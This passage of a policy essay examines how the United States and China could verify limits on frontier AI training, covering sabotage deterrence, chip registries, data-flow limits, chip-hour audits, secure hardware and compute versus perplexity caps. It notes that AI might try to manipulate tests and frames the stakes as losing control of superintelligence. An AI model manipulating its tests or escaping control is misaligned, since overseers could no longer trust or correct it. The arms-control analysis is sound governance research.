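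In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the proposal into three steps and estimates the chance of each, given the ones before it. Assuming the United States leads, Delaney sees a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. Delaney adds that even if such a standoff emerged, its survival would depend "crucially on verification", because each side would feel pressure to break out first if it could not confirm that the other was complying.

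### What a saboteur would need to see

A state that wants to threaten an AI project has to know when the project is becoming dangerous. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that chips and data centres are a poor guide to this, because better algorithms can bring sudden progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors, but its R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Spies might miss the next such advance. They might also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence.

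Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast the threat of sabotage with nuclear deterrence. A government can see missiles coming and knows that it must respond. AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. A state could use "salami tactics", adding a little computing power or automation at a time, so that its rival never finds a good moment to act.

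One red line Hendrycks has suggested is thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line comes very late, since such research might produce superintelligence before a rival could respond. AI's contribution to research also rises gradually, so there may be no clear moment when the line is crossed. Even METR, with its access to Anthropic's internal data, could say only that models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgement with less information and more at stake.

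Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to help states obtain inspections. MIRI argues that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to attack over a red line it cannot monitor, yet the threat is supposed to gain it the ability to monitor. The state could instead threaten something easier to find, such as a rival's other data centres or wider economy, but this would be much closer to blackmail or war.

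Sabotage would not necessarily stop a project either. Developers can go back to a saved copy of a model. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. MIRI's analysis recommends drawing red lines earlier, around chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily. States would then lose some of the benefits of advanced AI.

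Security also has to fall within a narrow range. Barnett and Scher point out that projects must be secure enough to keep models from terrorists and other private groups, but open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI helped developers block every covert attack, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

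Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility threatens peace in any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts a doctrine of sabotage. They expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have not specified exactly which cyberattack on the power grid would bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival has seemed eager to test the threshold. In their view, states can begin with espionage and threats, then develop inspections as they see the advantages of a more stable arrangement.

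Their first point is persuasive, since a state that feared subjugation or extinction might attack without any doctrine. But it strengthens the case for verification. If states that doubt they can control advanced AI are likely to threaten each other's projects anyway, better information makes them less likely to attack the wrong project or overlook a dangerous one. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks intelligence on a rival's AI would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while improving their intelligence and their resilience to AI-related threats. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps. If it came suddenly, a promise of restraint would be much harder to keep.

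### The case for lighter checks

Strict verification can do without intrusive inspections if intelligence agencies can detect violations by themselves. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with more than 100,000 leading chips of the 2023 generation hard to hide, and think agencies could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. A 30,000-chip training run in one building would therefore probably attract attention. The same run spread across six sites with 5,000 chips each would be harder to spot, and finding the buildings would not show what the chips were doing.

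An agreement could make spying easier without letting in inspectors. Several Cold War treaties, including the 1972 agreement limiting strategic missiles, barred each side from interfering with the satellites and other remote sensors its rival used to check compliance. States could make a similar promise about data centres. But the benefits would probably be unequal. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate than American ones, so espionage would reassure Beijing more than Washington. A spy with enough access to monitor a project may also be able to steal its secrets.

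Shared evidence could reduce the need for checks by bringing states' beliefs closer together. If the doubtful state lowers its estimate of the chance that its rival is confident from 10 to 2 per cent, its expected loss falls from 26 to about 5, the same reduction as from inspections that stop four violations in five. Wagman proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing more research by itself or trying harder to manipulate tests, and on which development steps they would then slow or pause. They would not have to agree first on the probability of losing control.

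But encouraging evidence about control would make every government that saw it more confident, and the temptation to cheat is strongest when all of them are confident. Sharing safety techniques has a similar drawback. If the techniques raised a rival's estimate of its chance of control from 70 to 80 per cent, inspectors would need a 50 per cent chance of detecting cheating, up from zero. The techniques might still be worth sharing, because they would make an accident less likely.

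Widespread doubt could also deter a confident government by making punishment harsher. MIRI's researchers argue on the book's website that if the major powers believed their survival was at stake, a leader who disagreed would probably not want to test them. As the earlier figures showed, a harsh enough punishment can deter even a confident state when detection is fairly weak. Such threats work best against a small or isolated state. Other governments would struggle to threaten the United States or China so severely, and these are the countries most able to build superintelligence.

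The most practical objection is that states may refuse an agreement that demands too much access. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. If a strict agreement would remove 90 per cent of the danger but had only a 20 per cent chance of being signed, it would remove 18 per cent of the danger on average. A light agreement that would remove half of the danger and had a 60 per cent chance of being signed would remove 30 per cent on average. In this example, negotiators should hold out for strict checks only if they think the chance of getting them is better than one in three.

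That calculation treats the choice as final. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to their full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as earlier arms control did. Governments could accept modest checks while they were doubtful and add stricter ones later. But a gradual start gives a cheater time to hide chips before inspectors arrive. An early record of where the chips are would limit this risk and save time if a government later changed its mind about control.

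## What inspectors would check under each belief about control

To deter a state that was 90 per cent sure it could control advanced AI, inspectors in the earlier example needed a 75 per cent chance of catching it in time if it cheated. Whether they could achieve that depends on what the state lets them see. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on verification, governments would want to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do.

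### Intelligence and whistleblowers

The least intrusive checks need nobody's permission. Satellites photograph data centres and measure their heat, and intelligence agencies intercept communications. These methods can find large data centres but rarely reveal what the chips inside are doing.

Employees might know about a violation, and whistleblower programmes give them a protected way to report it. An agreement can also let inspectors interview researchers. Scher and Thiergart think both methods are likely to work, since they have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, which makes it more practical to check what they are working on. But a secret project would choose its staff for loyalty, and an employee who talked to foreigners might risk prison.

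### Chip registries and site visits

A registry lists AI chips and their locations, starting at the factory if possible. Inspectors visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Eventually, a server at a known place could check a chip's location remotely by sending it a message and timing the reply. If the reply took 10 milliseconds, the chip would have to be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

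Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would make it hard to include in a treaty with China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. It is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

A registry misses chips that smugglers diverted or owners hid before the counting began. Its coverage also depends on what counts as an AI chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce compute limits, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether people could use consumer graphics cards to break an agreement. Even a perfect registry would show only where the chips were.

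### Limits on data flow

Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that run a finished model for customers mostly receive and send text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within small groups of chips but only slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips whose outside connections can carry text but not the data needed for joint training. Setting this up would require physical access and minor changes to existing equipment, but inspectors would not need to see any code.

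How much this achieves depends on the size of the forbidden run. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, one isolated group of 128 chips would need about 56 years to perform the 87-day run's 9 × 10^25 operations, but only seven and a half months to perform 10^24. Developers are also learning to train models over slower connections. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concluded that this progress had weakened the cluster limits in MIRI's draft agreement, and recommended registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed.

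Inspectors could also record the data flowing in and out of a cluster and examine it later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would do this by tapping the network cables. The records would provide evidence of what declared chips had done but would not help find undeclared ones.

### Accounts of chip-hours

A data centre with 30,000 chips has about 263 million chip-hours a year. The 87-day run would take 63 million of them, or 24 per cent. If the operator can prove that permitted work used more than 76 per cent of the year's chip-hours, too few remained for the run.

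The operator keeps a record of every job. Inspectors pick some jobs at random and repeat parts of them in another data centre to check that they match what the operator declared. If 24 per cent of the recorded chip-hours were false, six random checks would have an 80 per cent chance of hitting a false entry. A forbidden run of 10^24 operations would use only 0.26 per cent of the centre's chip-hours, so inspectors would need about 600 checks for the same chance of finding it.

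Some record-keeping already exists. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the European Union, the United States and China require developers to report on their own systems, but this cannot replace outside verification. The re-runs are harder because the operator has to hand over code and data. Both governments would have to trust the second data centre not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also warns that it would not be enough to check only totals, such as the number of operations used to train a model or the share of computing that goes to training.

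### Tamper-resistant hardware

Aarne and Petrie describe using secure processors to build the checks into the chips. These processors could save snapshots of a chip's memory and compare them with the job the operator had declared, or control which other chips that chip could connect to. A sealed case would destroy the chip if anyone tried to open it. Such hardware is more intrusive into a rival's computing than any other method, but it might expose the fewest secrets, because the processor could report only that a chip had complied with the rules. However, a single design flaw could affect every chip at once.

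Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Those two years have passed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey, found the general approach feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

Other estimates also depend on how hard governments try. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concluded that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware and, with serious effort, could verify rules on data centres within a few years. Shih and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that some methods were still more mature than others and that the methods needed more research and testing. An agreement signed in early 2027 would therefore have to begin with inspectors, cameras and slower cables.

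### Why hidden chips matter most

Suppose, using invented figures, that intelligence and whistleblowers have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a large forbidden run in time. A registry with visits also has a 30 per cent chance, data-flow limits have a 40 per cent chance, and chip-hour accounts and secure hardware have a 50 per cent chance each. If the methods work independently, states that combine them have the following chances.

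| Methods in use | Run on declared chips | Run on hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | 30% | 30% |
| Adding a registry and visits | 51% | 51% |
| Adding data-flow limits | 71% | 51% |
| Adding chip-hour accounts | 85% | 51% |
| Adding secure hardware | 93% | 51% |

In the earlier example, deterring a state that is certain it could control advanced AI takes an 83 per cent chance of detection. On declared chips, all the measures short of secure hardware are together enough to reach that level. But data-flow limits, accounts and secure processors work only on chips that inspectors know about. A determined cheater would use hidden chips, and improvements at declared sites would not raise the chance of catching it above 51 per cent. If intelligence and the registry each had a 50 per cent chance of exposing the cheater, up from 30 per cent, the combined chance would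 rise to 75 per cent. Governments that want strict verification should therefore probably spend first on tracking chips and protecting informants.

### How secrecy limits verification

As in biology, inspections that reassure one state can expose the other's secrets. Daley describes how this can become a loop. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. This leaves doubt about its compliance, which politicians in the other country use to demand more access, and that demand worsens the fear of spying.

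Better technology may not break the loop. AI that helps inspectors spot a forbidden run can also be used to infer sensitive information from harmless-looking records. For example, reports of when chips were busy might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better software. The inspected government has to consider what both current and future systems might extract from the data.

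Daley also argues that how much checking is adequate is a political decision. During negotiations over a nuclear test ban, scientists knew that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of the ban assumed this would be easy and said any chance of it was unacceptable. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. Opponents of an AI agreement could respond the same way to each new method of hiding a training run.

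Daley proposes "filterability" as a remedy. Inspectors would receive only the fact they need, such as whether a run stayed below the cap, and the inspected state could check what they had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile government. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, amodo recommends a similar approach, in which the parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check and keep everything else private, including the models and customers' data.

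### Matching checks to beliefs

Whether a government accepts the exposure depends on how much harm the additional checks would prevent. Chip-hour accounts reveal a lot, but in the table above they raise the chance of catching a run on declared chips from 71 to 85 per cent. Deterring a rival that is 90 per cent sure of control requires a 75 per cent chance. Without the accounts, that rival would not be deterred, and 29 per cent of its attempts would succeed.

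If both states were 90 per cent sure they could control advanced AI, each would expect to lose 120 with no checks and 35 with every check except the accounts, and the accounts would be worth 35 to each. A state that doubts control but sees a 10 per cent chance that its rival is confident would expect to lose 26 without checks, and the accounts would be worth only 8 to it. If it saw a 2 per cent chance, which is close to the case where both states doubt control, the accounts would be worth 1.5.

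Suppose the accounts expose secrets worth 10. Two confident states would accept them. Under mixed beliefs, the doubtful state would refuse, although its rival would be just as hard to deter. If a well-designed data centre for re-runs cut the value of the exposed secrets to 5, the doubtful state would accept under mixed beliefs, and decisions in the other two cases would stay the same. Technology that protects secrets may therefore make the most difference under mixed beliefs, which the United States and China seem to hold now.

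| Belief about control | Checks to keep | What states could drop | Risk of dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared confidence | Every available method, with inspectors permanently on site | Some inspectors, once secure hardware has proved itself | A flaw in the hardware could go unnoticed |
| Mixed beliefs | Intelligence, whistleblower protection, a full registry, continuous monitoring of large sites, data-flow limits and random re-runs | Inspectors' routine access to code and research plans | A confident government could make progress through research that uses few chips |
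| Shared disbelief | Intelligence, whistleblower protection, a registry and occasional visits | Data-flow limits, accounts, re-runs and permanent inspectors | A government that changed its mind could finish a run before stricter checks began |

The registry stays in all three packages because it exposes relatively little and saves time if a government changes its mind about control. Under shared disbelief, states could also install equipment for recording data flows and leave it switched off, so that stricter checks could begin sooner if they later wanted them.

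### Where existing proposals fall

MIRI's draft agreement is stricter than the package for shared confidence, although its authors are convinced that nobody can yet control superintelligence. (They want to stop governments that are not convinced.) It sets three limits, measured in operations:

- training a new model with more than 10^24 is forbidden;
- further training of a model that existed before the agreement may not exceed 10^23;
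- any run above 10^22 needs approval.

To get approval, a developer would have to submit all its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would each have to agree in writing. Inspectors could not take data away. The developer could use only techniques from an approved list. The agreement's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also permit larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

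The draft would require states to declare any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading chip of the 2023 generation. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so a forbidden run of 10^24 would take nearly two years. A cluster of 2,000 H100s could finish that run in under six days. The limit is meant to make a forbidden run on unmonitored chips too slow to be practical. But a declared centre with 30,000 chips could finish the same run in less than a day, so MIRI wants inspectors to have continuous access to such sites.

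In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The governments try to slow algorithmic progress while the supply of computing power keeps growing, and developers must publish their ideas. The plan therefore limits how many chips a country may use less strictly than MIRI's draft does, but developers would have to disclose secrets that MIRI's inspectors would protect. The project also describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which its supporters hope would gain more than 25 years.

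One reader of the announcement wanted secrecy instead, with Chinese officials stationed in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any highly efficient way to build superintelligence, and each could use it without the other knowing. The deal would last only if both feared losing control enough to hold back anyway, which the second reader thought "not impossible" but much harder than persuading them to sign in the first place. If algorithms become that efficient, chip checks will no longer be enough, and the agreement will have to rely on both governments doubting that they could control a superintelligence.

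Shih and colleagues offer options rather than a fixed level of strictness. They discuss how the United States and China could turn broad commitments into specific claims that each could check, and they group the methods into "oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification". As the names suggest, oversight relies mainly on people, proof on evidence that outsiders can test, and infrastructure on the chips and data centres themselves. States that agreed advanced AI could not be controlled might need only some oversight, while rivals confident they could control it would want all three.

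Proof-based methods have support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University, Dong says that well-designed systems can keep records of which model ran and what it did, in a form that reveals later changes. Cryptography can then prove to an outsider that something happened without disclosing the model or its data. But a proof about a declared model can't reveal an undeclared one, so these methods would still need a registry.

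Daley's own example is a lighter agreement. The United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors check it, but would still be free to run it. This would reduce the chance of surprise without limiting anyone's progress. The agreement would suit two states that expected to stay roughly level, but a leading state that hoped for a decisive advantage would have little reason to accept it. Two governments that doubted they could control advanced AI might find it too weak, because it would warn them of a dangerous run without giving them the right to stop it.

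### Compute or perplexity

All these checks depend on what an agreement measures. Operations are convenient because inspectors can count them during a run, but they are becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Rahman notes that California's AI law and the 2023 US executive order both set thresholds at 10^26. An international cap at that level would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

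Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had usually been too high. A foreign government that relied on them could have wrongly accused Anthropic of breaking a compute cap. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent progress, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If so, limiting a country's total supply of chips could slow progress even if capping each training run did not.

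Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability *p*₁ to the first word fragment that actually appears, *p*₂ to the second and so on, then over *N* fragments

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*), with *n* = *N*.

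A model that always gave the correct next fragment of text a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would score 1. Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and none would pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

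Perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as bigger runs, so a limit based on it would go out of date more slowly than one based on compute. It can also reveal sudden changes. OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity itself rose from about 2 per cent to about 14 per cent.

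Kaplan considers the measure an excellent research tool, partly because it can help forecast how strong a model will be, but objects to basing a limit on it. The measure describes a model after pre-training and ignores the reinforcement learning that follows, in which developers reward the model for solving problems. It therefore misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan adds that developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

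Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how large this gap might be, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capabilities rose 52 per cent as fast as they did among the best of these models. A perplexity cap might therefore slow progress by half at most. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models, especially if a cap left them no other way to improve.

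Perplexity is also harder for a foreign inspector to check than compute. Counting operations requires records from the chips, whereas testing perplexity requires access to the model and assurance that it is the one the developer trained. Scher and Thiergart suggest running such tests in a sealed part of a chip that executes only code both sides have approved, but they doubt that existing chips could resist a well-equipped government. American laboratories that broadly trust one another could adopt perplexity limits soon. For the United States and China, combining limits on compute before and after pre-training looks more practical, with perplexity used as a warning that the limits need to change.

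### How close to set the cap

How precise inspectors must be depends on how far the cap is below the point where control becomes doubtful. Suppose that point is a training run of 10^26 operations, which would take the 30,000-chip data centre 96 days. If the cap is 10^24, a forbidden run passes it on the first day, and other governments have 95 days to notice and respond. If the cap is 8 × 10^25, the run doesn't pass it until day 77, which leaves them 19 days.

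A small measurement error also matters more under the higher cap. If inspectors' measurements can be 30 per cent too low, a run they record as 8 × 10^25 operations may have passed the danger point, while the same error would be harmless under the lower cap. A cheater would also have less to hide under the higher cap. It could declare the first 8 × 10^25 operations and conceal only the remaining 2 × 10^25, about 5 per cent of the centre's yearly chip-hours, whereas under the lower cap it would have to conceal 26 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of finding a false entry, inspectors would therefore need to re-run about 30 samples under the higher cap and about five under the lower one.

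The lower cap allows these coarser checks only if governments are willing to overlook small violations. MIRI is unwilling to do so because nobody knows where the danger point is, so its draft combines a low cap with finer checks. The danger point also falls over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a danger point of 10^26 operations would drop to 8 × 10^25 in about eleven weeks and to 10^24 in a little over four years. MIRI wants to restrict research on algorithms partly to slow this decline.

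Governments that disagree about control will also disagree about how much margin a cap leaves. A government that expects to lose control at 10^25 operations would think a cap of 8 × 10^25 offers no protection, while one that expects to keep control up to 10^27 would consider it needlessly strict. A low cap would satisfy the first government but give the second more reason to cheat, because it would forbid many systems that the second believes it could use safely.
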